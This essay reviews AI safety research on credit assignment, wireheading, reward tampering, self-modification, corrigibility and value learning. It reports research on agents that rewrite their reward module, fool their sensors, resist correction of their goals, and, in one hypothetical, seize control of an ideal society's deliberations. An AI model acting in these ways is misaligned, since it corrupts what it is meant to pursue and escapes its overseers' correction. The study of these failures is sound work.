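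Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) found the opposite in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*. In their system, three models each describe one region of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines the descriptions into a report. The system did slightly worse when they rewarded each regional model by how much the report's score fell without its description than when all the models shared a reward. On one measure of whether reports identify the right medical findings, it scored 0.518, compared with 0.556 under the shared reward.

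Their explanation is that the combining model is never missing a description in actual use. The payment therefore depends partly on how well the model copes with the gap, which has little to do with the quality of the description. By Wolpert and Tumer's argument, the payment should still favour descriptions that improve the report, since the report written without a description cannot depend on it. But the unfamiliar situation adds noise, and with only four models there was little noise to remove. Difference rewards help more in systems like the one in Tumer and Wolpert's experiment, which had at least 100 devices.

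### Rules that pay one another

An agent can also let its parts pay each other, without a central calculation. John Holland designed an internal economy of this kind, called the bucket brigade, for systems made up of many small rules. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a series of auctions. At each step the rules bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it. The last rule in a successful chain receives the reward from outside.

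Suppose hanging a door earns a reward of 10 and requires a door frame. At first, only the rule that hangs the door makes money. It can then bid for the chance to act when a frame is in place, and its bid goes to the rule that built the frame. That rule can now bid for the materials, and so on. Over many rounds, the reward passes back along the chain, even though the rule that builds frames has no information about doors and responds only to the price of a frame.

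Rules can profit from this arrangement without helping. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski describes parasites that became rich by activating useful rules. In the door example, a rule might win the auction after the frame is up, do nothing, and collect the door-hanger's bid at the next step. It profits whenever it pays the frame-builder less than it receives.

A cleverer rule could avoid paying parasites, but each rule is supposed to be a tiny fragment of a thought process, and deciding which rules to pay is a hard problem. According to Demski, this difficulty split the field. Holland's followers kept the internal economy, while a rival school evolved whole sets of rules and judged each set by its overall performance. This removes the payments that parasites exploit, but it also removes any information about which rule in a set was responsible for the result.

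Others tried to repair the economy. According to Chang and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber added a requirement in 1987 that payments conserve credit, so that one rule receives only what another has paid. They say Eric Baum observed in 1996 that the ideal bid is the total reward the whole system can expect if this rule acts now and the best rules act afterwards. Baum's system, Hayek, introduced new rules and removed those that ran out of money. Bankruptcy is a useful test of a rule only if credit is conserved, because otherwise a useless rule can survive on money that no rule earned. But according to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that the bidding in any of these systems leads to the best behaviour of the whole.

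### An auction with a proof

Chang and colleagues give such a proof for a different auction. Each part can change the situation in one way, such as moving right. Before every step, the parts bid for the right to make their change. The winner owns the situation for one step, collects any reward from the environment, and then sells the new situation to the winner of the next auction. If it has made the situation worse, it takes the loss by reselling at a lower price.

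In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that the best strategy in a single auction of this kind is to bid what the item is worth to you. Someone else's bid sets the price you pay, and bidding above your true value only helps you win items at a loss.

In a sequence of auctions, an item is worth the reward the part collects plus the discounted price it gets at the next step. Chang and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every part to bid Baum's ideal amount, meaning that no part gains by changing only its own strategy. The highest bidder is then always the part that should act, and the system as a whole behaves optimally, although each part maximizes only its own profit on the current step.

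In this equilibrium, the parasite in the door example cannot profit if a later payment is worth less than the same payment now. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the door-hanger bids 10 for a finished frame. An idle part could buy the frame and resell it for 10 one step later, but that 10 is worth only 9 now, so it bids 9 and the door-hanger outbids it.

This equilibrium exists even if there is only one copy of each part, but the seller can then receive more than the buyer pays, because the second-price rule charges the buyer the second-highest bid while the seller receives the highest. A part could bid 100, pay 4, and make the seller's action look very valuable. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and to prevent it they include at least two copies of every part. The two highest bids are then equal in the equilibrium, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

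Competition between copies also makes it harder for training to settle in a state where a part wins with an absurd bid. In an example by Chang and colleagues, two parts value a situation at 1 and 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The wrong part wins, and neither can gain by changing its bid, since the second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2. Such a state is still possible with copies. If one part bids 100 and all the others, copies included, bid 0, no part can gain by changing its bid. The theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists, so the parts may not reach it.

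So experiments have to settle whether they do. In one, the system starts at the left end of a row of positions, and the only reward, 0.8, is for reaching the right end within 20 steps. Systems without copies failed to learn the best behaviour. When the seller received more than the buyer paid, the parts for moving left outbid those for moving right, even though there was no reward on the left. The version that learned fastest had copies and paid the seller exactly what the buyer paid.

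In a harder test, parts that each rotate or shift an image had to turn distorted handwritten digits into a form that a fixed classifier could recognize. A correct classification earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the system averaged 0.933. In a third test, a system of bidders had learned to reach a green goal by choosing among ready-made skills. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward to a blue goal, the bidders adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills. Less of what they had learned had to change, perhaps because each bidder learns only from its own trades.

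### What the payment leaves out

Both the difference reward and the auction start from a number for the whole system, so they can reward parts only for what that number measures. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a version of this problem in a model of jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose a stair-builder has ten hours to divide between cutting treads, which the agent can count, and fastening them, which it cannot check. Let the value of the stairs be √c + √f, where c and f are the hours spent cutting and fastening. Five hours on each gives the highest value, about 4.47. Any payment per tread gives the stair-builder a reason to spend all ten hours cutting, and the value falls to about 3.16. Stronger payment for the measured task makes the result worse by drawing effort away from the unmeasured one.

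An employer may do better with a flat wage, because people often do decent work without being paid for each piece of it. A flat wage would not work for a part trained only by reward, because the part has nothing to learn from if every action earns the same. The agent can instead fix the number of hours for each task, which works like Shah's limits on subgoals, or find some way to inspect the fastenings.

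The difference reward, D, does not solve this problem. If the agent calculates G from the number of treads, D also ignores the fastenings. With this problem in mind, Baba and colleagues asked six physicians to compare ten of their system's reports with the originals, without telling them which was which. Training had rewarded the system for including the right findings and for resembling the originals in wording. The physicians also judged qualities such as readability and usefulness, and rated the two sets as comparable. Ten reports are a small sample, but such a check can reveal problems that a higher training score would not show.

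When the agent measures several things, it can avoid combining them too early. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a separate difference for each of a team's objectives. A part that made the team faster but less safe would get a positive figure for speed and a negative one for safety, and training would then combine them according to that part's preferences. The separate figures show what a part gives up for its gains, as long as someone measures it.

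### Who works out the credit

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in strategy, and asks what it takes to solve it. He thinks backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in neural networks, essentially does what the bucket brigade was meant to do, since it passes credit back along a chain correctly. But backpropagation needs an objective whose value it can calculate for any small change in the network. An agent acting in the world doesn't have this, because it learns only how well it did, not how well it would have done if it had acted differently.

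Predictions are easier to correct than decisions. Someone who forecasts rain and gets sunshine knows which forecast was wrong and what the right one would have been, but a shop owner who makes a loss knows neither which decision caused it nor what the alternatives would have earned. Demski calls this lack of information the gradient gap, and concludes that an agent has to fill it with predictions. For example, a company can work out whom to blame for poor sales because it has a model of how its products, costs and customers are connected. The second term of the difference reward is also a prediction of this kind, unless the agent can run the system again without the part.

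Demski argues that even so-called model-free learning, which seems to be an exception, usually relies on something similar. It may need a simulator, a division of experience into separate episodes, or a critic that predicts future reward. Some methods credit every earlier action with whatever reward follows and let the errors average out. As far as he can tell, this works only if the agent encounters the same situations repeatedly.

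Demski concludes that an agent seems to need an "incorruptible" layer that learns to predict and a second layer that learns to act on the predictions. He finds this unsatisfying because practical concerns should influence what an agent chooses to predict, but allowing that influence risks the kind of corruption that parasites caused in the bucket brigade. Evolution manages without a separate predictor only because it learns from which organisms survive and reproduce, and an organism cannot learn that way within its lifetime. He calls the argument conjectural and "slightly crazy", and later wrote that he would substantially rewrite the post.

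Chang and colleagues' auction, published the following year, only partly fits this pattern. Every bid is a prediction of future reward, and the parts that make these predictions also profit from acting, so nothing shields the predictions from the parts' interests. The auction discourages inflated bids by making a part pay for them, provided that a copy of the part is bidding nearly as much. But this only works inside the market. The money still comes from an outside reward, and if a part can influence how the agent measures that reward, every price in the chain will adjust to the false figure.

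## A planner and the module that holds its utility function

An agent's measure of success has to exist somewhere, perhaps in a computer program or in a person with a button, so an agent that acts on the world may be able to change it. An agent is wireheading if it raises the signal that reports success instead of succeeding. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats soon became addicted to pressing the button that activated the electrodes, and even forgot to eat and sleep. A capable game-playing agent could do something similar in some versions of Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. The agent could use the bug to set its own score.

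An agent can be made of a planner and a separate utility module. The planner generates possible plans and predicts their outcomes, and the module scores those outcomes. The planner does not contain the goal, so its pointer to the goal is its connection to the module. Unlike a worker in a maze, which cannot reach the program that calculates its reward, this planner directs everything the agent does, and some of its plans may involve rewriting the module.

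### Two ways to connect them

The planner can treat the module as one more object in the world, predict what it will report, and pick the plan with the highest predicted report. Or it can run each imagined future through the module as it is now. Let P(h | p) be the probability of a future h if the agent follows plan p. Let U be the present module and U_h the module as it would be at the end of h. The two ways of scoring a plan are then

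predicted report: Σ_h P(h | p) U_h(h)

present evaluation: Σ_h P(h | p) U(h).

Suppose the module counts cups of tea. Plan A makes 3 cups. Plan B makes none and rewrites the module to return 100.

| Plan | Predicted report | Present evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A: make 3 cups | 3 | 3 |
| B: rewrite the module | 100 | 0 |

Both planners have the same beliefs, and both expect the rewritten module to output 100. But the planner that uses the present module evaluates plan B's outcome, a future with no tea, with a module that still counts cups, so it has no reason to carry out the plan, although it could.

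Designers could instead try to discourage tampering by a planner that predicts reports. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a box inside the agent that issues the rewards and punishes attempts to modify it. If the box subtracts 1,000 for tampering, plan B scores −900. A plan that first disables the part that detects tampering still scores 100, so the designers have to block that too. They find it striking that the planner can keep finding ways around new defences, yet this problem vanishes when the planner uses the box itself to evaluate its plans. They credit this last design to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which called such agents observation-utility maximizers.

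*Stable Pointers to Value* (Demski, 2017) compares the two designs to the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is on the Seine" uses the word to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word. One planner maximizes whatever fits the description "the function in the utility module", and the other maximizes the function that is currently there. Similarly, someone told to follow the note on the fridge could do the task written on it or replace the note with an easier one.

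### A module that is unsure of the goal

The present module may be wrong or incomplete, and an agent that always trusted it would never learn better. Dewey's design therefore averages over many possible utility functions, weighted by how probable each would be given everything that happens in the imagined future:

Σ_h P(h | p) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its customer wants tea and a 40 percent chance that she wants coffee. It scores one point for each cup of the right drink. If it makes 3 cups of tea without asking, its expected score is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If it asks first, it has time for only 2 cups, but both will be right, so its score is 2. The agent therefore asks, even though it has no separate goal of learning.

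This formula scores a plan by what the agent will later believe about its goal. The post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this does not permit wireheading in the usual sense, although it seems to repeat the mistake of the planner that predicts reports. Updating the utility function here is an abstract process. The rule P(U | h) settles in advance which actions and observations can count as evidence about the goal, and rewriting the agent's memory is just another event in h.

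But the rule has to weigh evidence correctly. Suppose the agent can get the customer to read the word "tea" aloud from a card, without losing any time, and then make 3 cups of tea. A sound rule gives this reading no weight as evidence, so the plan scores 1.8 and asking remains better. If the rule instead takes any mention of tea as proof that she wants tea, the plan scores 3, and the agent has her read the card instead of asking her.

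With the sound rule, the average probability of "tea" after the conversation is 60 percent whatever the agent does, but with the careless rule the agent can push it to 100 percent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change its expected result. They explain that a sound rule is hard to find because the agent never observes the intended reward. It therefore cannot learn from experience how evidence relates to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but that assumption does not describe answers the agent has tampered with.

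### The easy and the hard problem

Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when nobody can build a module that scores outcomes correctly by itself, for example because the goal is to satisfy a person. In a follow-up post, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he writes that the designer has to somehow define how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to.

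Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. If the module scores futures by how satisfied people are at the end, the present module gives a high score to a plan to hand out the drug, and the agent has no need to rewrite the module. The module contains a pointer to people's wishes, and the agent can change those wishes. Approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would most approve of, are one attempt to avoid this problem by leaving more of the judgment to the human.

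### Would an agent rewrite its own goal?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested this argument mathematically. In their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and can also choose a new utility function for its future self. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, with a discount factor γ. They compare three agents:

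- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts its later actions as if a modification would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that a modified future self will act on its new goal.

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then no longer has a reason to play carefully. Suppose γ is 0.9, and careful play earns 0.6 per step on average while careless play earns 0.1.

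| Agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, because a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible value. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might replace its goal by accident. The realistic agent expects that replacing its goal would lead to one more careful move followed by careless ones, worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 in total, so it keeps its goal.

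Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove each of these results in general. For the realistic agent, they prove that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function. In 2012, Bill Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. The new proof covers all optimal policies, so safety no longer depends on how the agent breaks ties. The proof applies to the histories that actually occur and assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

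Goal preservation is a problem if the goal is wrong, because a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If learning works by changing that function, the agent has reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program hacking the software that reports who won, because this would change the input to its utility function but not the function itself.

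### Letting people correct the module

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues took up the problem of correction three years later. They call using the present module "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function, and think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007. Let S_t be the state of the world and Θ_t the reward function in force at time t. An ordinary agent at time k maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times, while a current-RF agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). The current-RF agent therefore needs to simulate future states and evaluate them with a reward function it can consult. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this combination as an "elegant solution" to wireheading.

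The function in force can still change from one step to the next. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function starts out reversed, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The grid also has two special squares that switch the values between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them.

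A current-RF agent might push rocks in for a while, get corrected, and then push them out again. When it plans, it can take this possible change of goal into account, or ignore it and assume its present function will govern all its later actions. The following table applies their results to a simplified grid with one rock and one diamond, in which the agent passes the user unless it detours.

| Agent | Best behaviour | Reward received | Intended reward |
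|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both values to +1 and delivers both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Current-RF, considers later changes | Avoids the user and delivers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Current-RF, ignores later changes | Passes the user, is now after diamonds, and delivers one | 1 | 1 |

An agent that considers later changes to its utility function protects the present one, including its errors, and corresponds to the realistic agent in the chess example. An agent that ignores such changes resembles the ignorant agent, whose indifference looked like a defect because the agent might damage itself. Here that indifference lets the user correct a mistake. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection against accidents matters more than openness to correction. Everitt and Hutter (2018) had already distinguished these two kinds of agent as self-corruption aware and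 unaware in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*.

Their guarantee for the agent that ignores changes depends on the assumptions that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The guarantee for an agent that considers later changes needs a third assumption, that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

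They also describe an agent that plans for corrections without trying to control them. It works out what the reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximizes that function. In the grid, it would predict that the user would have asked for diamonds, so it would deliver them. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

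These results describe what optimal agents would do, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues name practical algorithms and experiments as the next step. Alex Turner has objected more broadly that trained agents do not seek reward.

### The delusion box

Using the present module does not help if the agent can feed it false input. Suppose the tea-making module counts cups in the image from a camera, and plan C is to hold a photograph of 50 full cups in front of the lens. Plan C leaves the module unchanged, and the present module gives the imagined image a score of 50, so plan C beats plan A under both ways of scoring. In 2011, Ring and Orseau introduced an extreme version, the delusion box, which an agent builds around itself to control everything it observes.

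Dewey's utility functions take the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input, so in principle they can give a low score to holding up a photograph. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward only following that policy. In one of their grids, the policy is to take one step up, then steps to the right, then stop. But a designer who could write down such a function could just as well program the steps directly.

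In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski concedes that an observation-utility agent has an incentive to fool itself. His example is a system that should build bridges but instead plays a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Designers can teach the module to recognize a television set, but they cannot foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the agent keeps learning while the module stays the same. He proposes feeding the module the agent's model of the world instead of its camera images. In that model, plan C involves a photograph but yields no tea, so the module gives it 0. A trick nobody had foreseen would fail for the same reason. He adds that a module that learns its goal from labelled examples may also learn the wrong concept.

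In 2012, Hibbard proposed basing rewards on the agent's beliefs. The module then relies on another pointer, because it must correctly read beliefs that another part of the agent has formed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a case in which one world-model represents 90 percent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If nobody updates the module, it will reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that plans for its later goals therefore has reason to stop its world-model from changing, or to update the module along with it. The beliefs must also be informative, but the world-model need not track whether the cups contain tea if no observation could ever reveal it.

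### Feedback from somewhere else

Sometimes an agent has no module it can trust and consult, only reports of reward that may be false. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The paper examines whether an agent could learn to discount such reports.

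Without further assumptions, it cannot. Suppose each state in a world has a true reward r between 0 and 1. In another possible world, each state's true reward is 1 − r, but the sensor's errors produce exactly the same reports. The agent cannot tell these worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. As a result, in the worst case, any agent falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst agent does. The robot cannot know whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse.

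They then assume that at most q states give false reports, and that designers have made certain other states safe, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory. Even under these assumptions, an agent that reasons carefully about corruption can still do almost as badly as possible. A major reason is that in standard reinforcement learning each state reports its own value, so a corrupt state can overstate its value, which Demski and Garrabrant call being "self-aggrandizing".

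In decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent can learn about a state without being in it. For example, a robot might read a story in which someone gets into trouble for standing in the shower all day. If three different states report on the shower and at most one gives false reports, at least two of the reports are true, so the robot can go with the majority. If up to q states are corrupt, reports from 2q + 1 different states are enough. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues judge learning from stories to be one of the safest methods they examined, because of how its feedback is arranged. The majority rule fails if a single fault affects many states, for example if the robot misreads every story in the same way.

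*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies decoupling to training with human approval. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and receives approval or disapproval of the other. Suppose people rate an honest action 1 and tampering 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the approval returned at that step. In ordinary training, tampering then receives 10 and honesty 1, so tampering is reinforced.

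Suppose the agent currently tampers in a tenth of cases. With decoupling, tampering adds a false 10 to the approval a tenth of the time, whichever action the person is judging. The average approval is 1 + 1 = 2 for the honest action and 0 + 1 = 1 for tampering, so training still favours honesty, because the false bonus is the same for both actions. If tampering instead added 20, and only when the person was judging a tampering action, the averages would be 1 for honesty and 2 for tampering, so training would favour tampering.

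### A utility function that is too costly to run

An observation-utility agent has to run its module on every future it considers. Scoring a staircase properly required finding the best design for the rest of the house, and some utility functions are far harder to compute. In *Stable Pointers to Value*, Demski considers an AI whose goal is to do whatever an ideal version of human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The AI cannot simulate such a society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. Its uncertainty is logical, like that of someone who has not worked out a long multiplication, because the answer is already fixed.

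The planner is therefore predicting the module's output again. This would be harmless if the output did not depend on the planner's own choices. But suppose the AI realizes that the ideal society would contain an exact copy of it. The society might have worked out that its purpose is to judge the real world, and built a detailed simulation of that world, including the AI, to help it do so. Suppose also that the copy could escape the simulation and take control of the society's deliberations.

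The copy runs the same program on the same information as the AI, so it makes the same choice. If the AI adopts the policy of seizing control wherever it can, the copy seizes control of the society, and the society's verdict becomes whatever is easiest to satisfy. Suppose honest work in the real world would score 0.7 under the society's free verdict, and the policy of seizing control would score 0.5 because seizing control takes effort away from the work. Every outcome scores 1 under a verdict the copy controls. The AI therefore chooses to seize control, which scores 1, over honest work, which scores 0.7.

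The module's definition of the goal is unchanged, and no part of the agent has fed false input to a camera. The hard problem has still appeared in a design meant to solve the easy one. Designers could try to specify a society that never builds copies of the AI, but the AI's safety would then depend on predicting what an imaginary society does.

Demski's remedy is for the AI to ignore any influence its choice has on its estimate of its own utility function. This is a form of indifference, which Stuart Armstrong developed for agents whose values may change. Designers can make an agent indifferent by compensating it for the change. If it expects a utility of 10 under its present goal and only 4 after the goal changes, they add 6 when the change happens, so it has no reason to resist the change or bring it about. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) reports a full solution to the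 problem of manipulated value learning for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, though he allows that this setting may be too restrictive.

For the AI with a copy, let V be a possible verdict of the ideal society and E[V | a] the expected score by that verdict if the AI chooses a. The indifferent AI replaces

Σ_V P(V | a) E[V | a] with Σ_V P(V) E[V | a],

so that its choice still affects the world but no longer affects the verdict. Let q be the probability it gives to a captured verdict. Honest work then scores 0.7(1 − q) + q, and seizing control scores 0.5(1 − q) + q. Honest work is better for every q below 1. If the AI is already certain that its copy will seize control, both options score 1 and it has no reason to prefer either.

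Demski points out that this resembles causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action only by what it causes and treats everything else as fixed. Such an agent has a well-known problem dealing with copies of itself. Suppose two identical agents can each keep 1 for themselves or give 10 to the other. Neither agent's choice causes the other's, so each keeps the 1, when both could have had 10. Many theorists therefore want agents to take the correlation between their choices into account, yet in the ideal society it is safer to ignore such correlations.

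An AI that had to cooperate with copies in the real world but ignore the copy in the society would need to tell which correlations pass through its utility function. It would also have to keep improving its estimate of the verdict by thinking, while ignoring the effect of its own decisions on that verdict. This requires working out what would follow from a choice the AI may be able to prove it won't make, which Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem in decision theory.

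Indifference also gives the AI no reason to protect its goal. The AI would not try to corrupt the society's verdict, but it would not try to prevent an accident from corrupting it either. Similarly, when the goal refers to living people, an AI that is indifferent to its effect on their values has no motive to give them the drug or to reject a plan that changes their values as a side effect.

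## Pointing at human values through someone else's concepts

When an AI's goal is defined by what people want, the full goal exists only in their minds and involves concepts the AI may not share. People cannot write it down completely, so they provide examples, ratings or instructions, and the AI has to work out what these refer to. An agent that scores plans with its current utility function has no motive to rewrite that function, but it may still have learned the wrong concept.

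### What the labellers called a bridge

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski compares three ways to teach a system to build bridges, using situations that people have labelled "bridge" or "not a bridge".

The simplest approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on camera images, but the system can fool this classifier with a video. Training the classifier on the state of the system's world-model instead avoids this problem. This method can also handle new physics, because a system that revises its world-model can relearn the classifier from the original examples, described in the new terms.

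However, the world-model also includes the people who did the labelling, so "bridge" could mean "a situation the labellers marked as a bridge". Suppose the labellers got five of 100 examples wrong, perhaps by mistaking a pier for a bridge in fog. The ordinary concept of a bridge agrees with 95 of the labels, while the concept of what the labellers marked agrees with all 100, because it describes how the labels came about. A training process that selects for accuracy will therefore select the second concept. With perfect labels, both concepts would be equally accurate, so selecting for accuracy would not favour the right one.

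Designers can teach a classifier to reject videos by adding examples labelled "not a bridge", but these examples do not rule out the concept "what the labellers marked as a bridge". An example would count against that concept only if the labellers had marked it "bridge" and the system received the label "not a bridge", and this does not happen because the system trains on the labellers' marks. If the designers correct the five mistakes, the concept covers the corrected marks.

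A system with this concept may behave well as long as building bridges is the easiest way to get the right marks. Later it might build something that only looks like a bridge to inspectors. One commenter worried that such an AI would create stimuli that would "hack your brain if you were alive to see them".

In Demski's third design, people evaluate the system's hypotheses about what "bridge" means, for example by classifying made-up cases. One such case is a stone bridge in a world where nobody has ever labelled anything. It is a bridge by the ordinary concept but not by the concept of what labellers marked, so a person who answers "bridge" rules out the second concept. The system could still conclude that "bridge" means whatever the people answering the questions approve of. To rule that out, they would have to examine the hypothesis itself, and the system would have to explain its world-model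 in terms they understand, which Demski calls "its own pandora's box".

He shares the intuition that it should be enough to tell the system what mistake it is making. But he thinks fixing such failures requires changing how the system gets its feedback, as observation-utility agents did for wireheading.

### Caring about what nobody observes

John Wentworth starts from the person whose values the AI is supposed to learn. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, models her as an ideal reasoner whose world-model contains many variables X. She picks the action a with the highest value of

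E[u(X) | do(A = a)].

Here u is her utility function, E is the expected value according to her own world-model, and "do" means that she sets the action herself rather than learning that it happened. She observes a few of the variables directly, such as the light reaching her eyes. Most are latent variables, which she can only infer, such as trees, cars and other people's moods. Wentworth's central claim is that her utility depends mostly on latent variables. For example, if she wants a friend to be happy, she cares about his mood rather than a particular pattern of light from his face.

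This makes it hard to say what her utility function takes as input. The input cannot be a complete physical description of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields, or her own estimates, because she wants her friend to be happy, not to believe it falsely. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's world-model, correspond to the latent variables in her world-model, if any do. Wentworth took the name from Demski's posts and considers the problem the main conceptual barrier to getting AI to pursue what people want.

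His first example is an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. Suppose she values a world without genocide at 100 and a world with one at 0, and preventing the genocide visibly lowers a world's value by 2. If the pictures show no sign of killing, she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a genocide is happening.

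| World | Her rating | Actual value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide prevented | 97 | 98 |
| Genocide, unreported | 99 | 0 |
| Genocide, in the news | 0 | 0 |

An AI that maximizes her ratings chooses the unreported genocide. Wentworth points out that this explanation assumes the last column exists, meaning that her utility has a true value that can differ from her estimate.

The AI could ask her to rate its actions instead. But she would have to foresee all of an action's consequences, which requires an accurate world-model that can represent the action. A premodern thinker asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering might have no concept for it.

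She may also care about people she will never meet. Since an agent only has to compare its options, she never needs to work out how happy they are, and nothing she does reveals how much she cares. Wentworth showed in a comment that the same difficulty applies to people she knows. Let o be everything she will observe, and define a new utility function

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(A = a)].

The function u′ averages over the latent variables, so it depends only on her observations and actions. Every action has the same expected value under u′ as under u, so someone who maximized u′ would make the same choices. We therefore cannot tell from her behaviour whether she cares about her friend's happiness or only about signs of it. An AI that learned u′ by watching her might fake those signs, using methods she never had.

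Even in hindsight, people cannot always tell whether they got what they wanted. In a later review of his post, Wentworth imagines people paying to have names engraved on a plaque that is then launched out of the solar system. If a worker left the names off, the buyers might never find out, but they still would not have got what they wanted.

Some of the latent variables a person cares about correspond to nothing in the world. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her. Several readers saw no problem, since at worst the AI would waste some effort. In a set of clarifications in 2021, Demski gave an example in which the belief matters more to her. Almost everyone she knows tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and uses this to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. If she learned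 that ghosts do not exist, she would no longer trust herself to know what is right. Even if the AI could perfectly predict how her values would change, that would not settle what it should do, because she does not currently trust that change.

Alex Turner found such cases contrived. He argued that most of what moves someone to protect her family does not depend on ghosts. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, added that people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to conform or because they like incense.

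Demski's example of depression is harder to dismiss. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model all of those problems in detail without having a variable for depression, even though people want to be rid of depression.

### Whose model to use

An AI that plans with a person's world-model will repeat her mistakes. If it plans with a more accurate model, the things she cares about may not be defined in that model. Wentworth adds that designers cannot avoid this problem by building the AI's model more carefully, because they cannot choose the person's model.

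*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) shows that a single agent can face the same difficulty when it changes its model of the world. An ontology is the set of things and states that such a model contains. Suppose an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no atoms, and it can no longer tell which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent whose goal refers only to its own perceptions would avoid it, but he rejects that solution because people want agents to change the world.

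De Blanc instead translates the goal. Let U be the utility function on the old ontology, and let φ map each state s of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of s is the expected value of U(φ(s)). To find φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back with little loss of accuracy. A program searches for the pair with the smallest total error.

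His test case is an agent that believes its corridor has four squares. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends with the ends, the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third, and the middle square with either the old second or the old third, with about equal probability. The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the translation would also have given the middle square a value of about 0.5.

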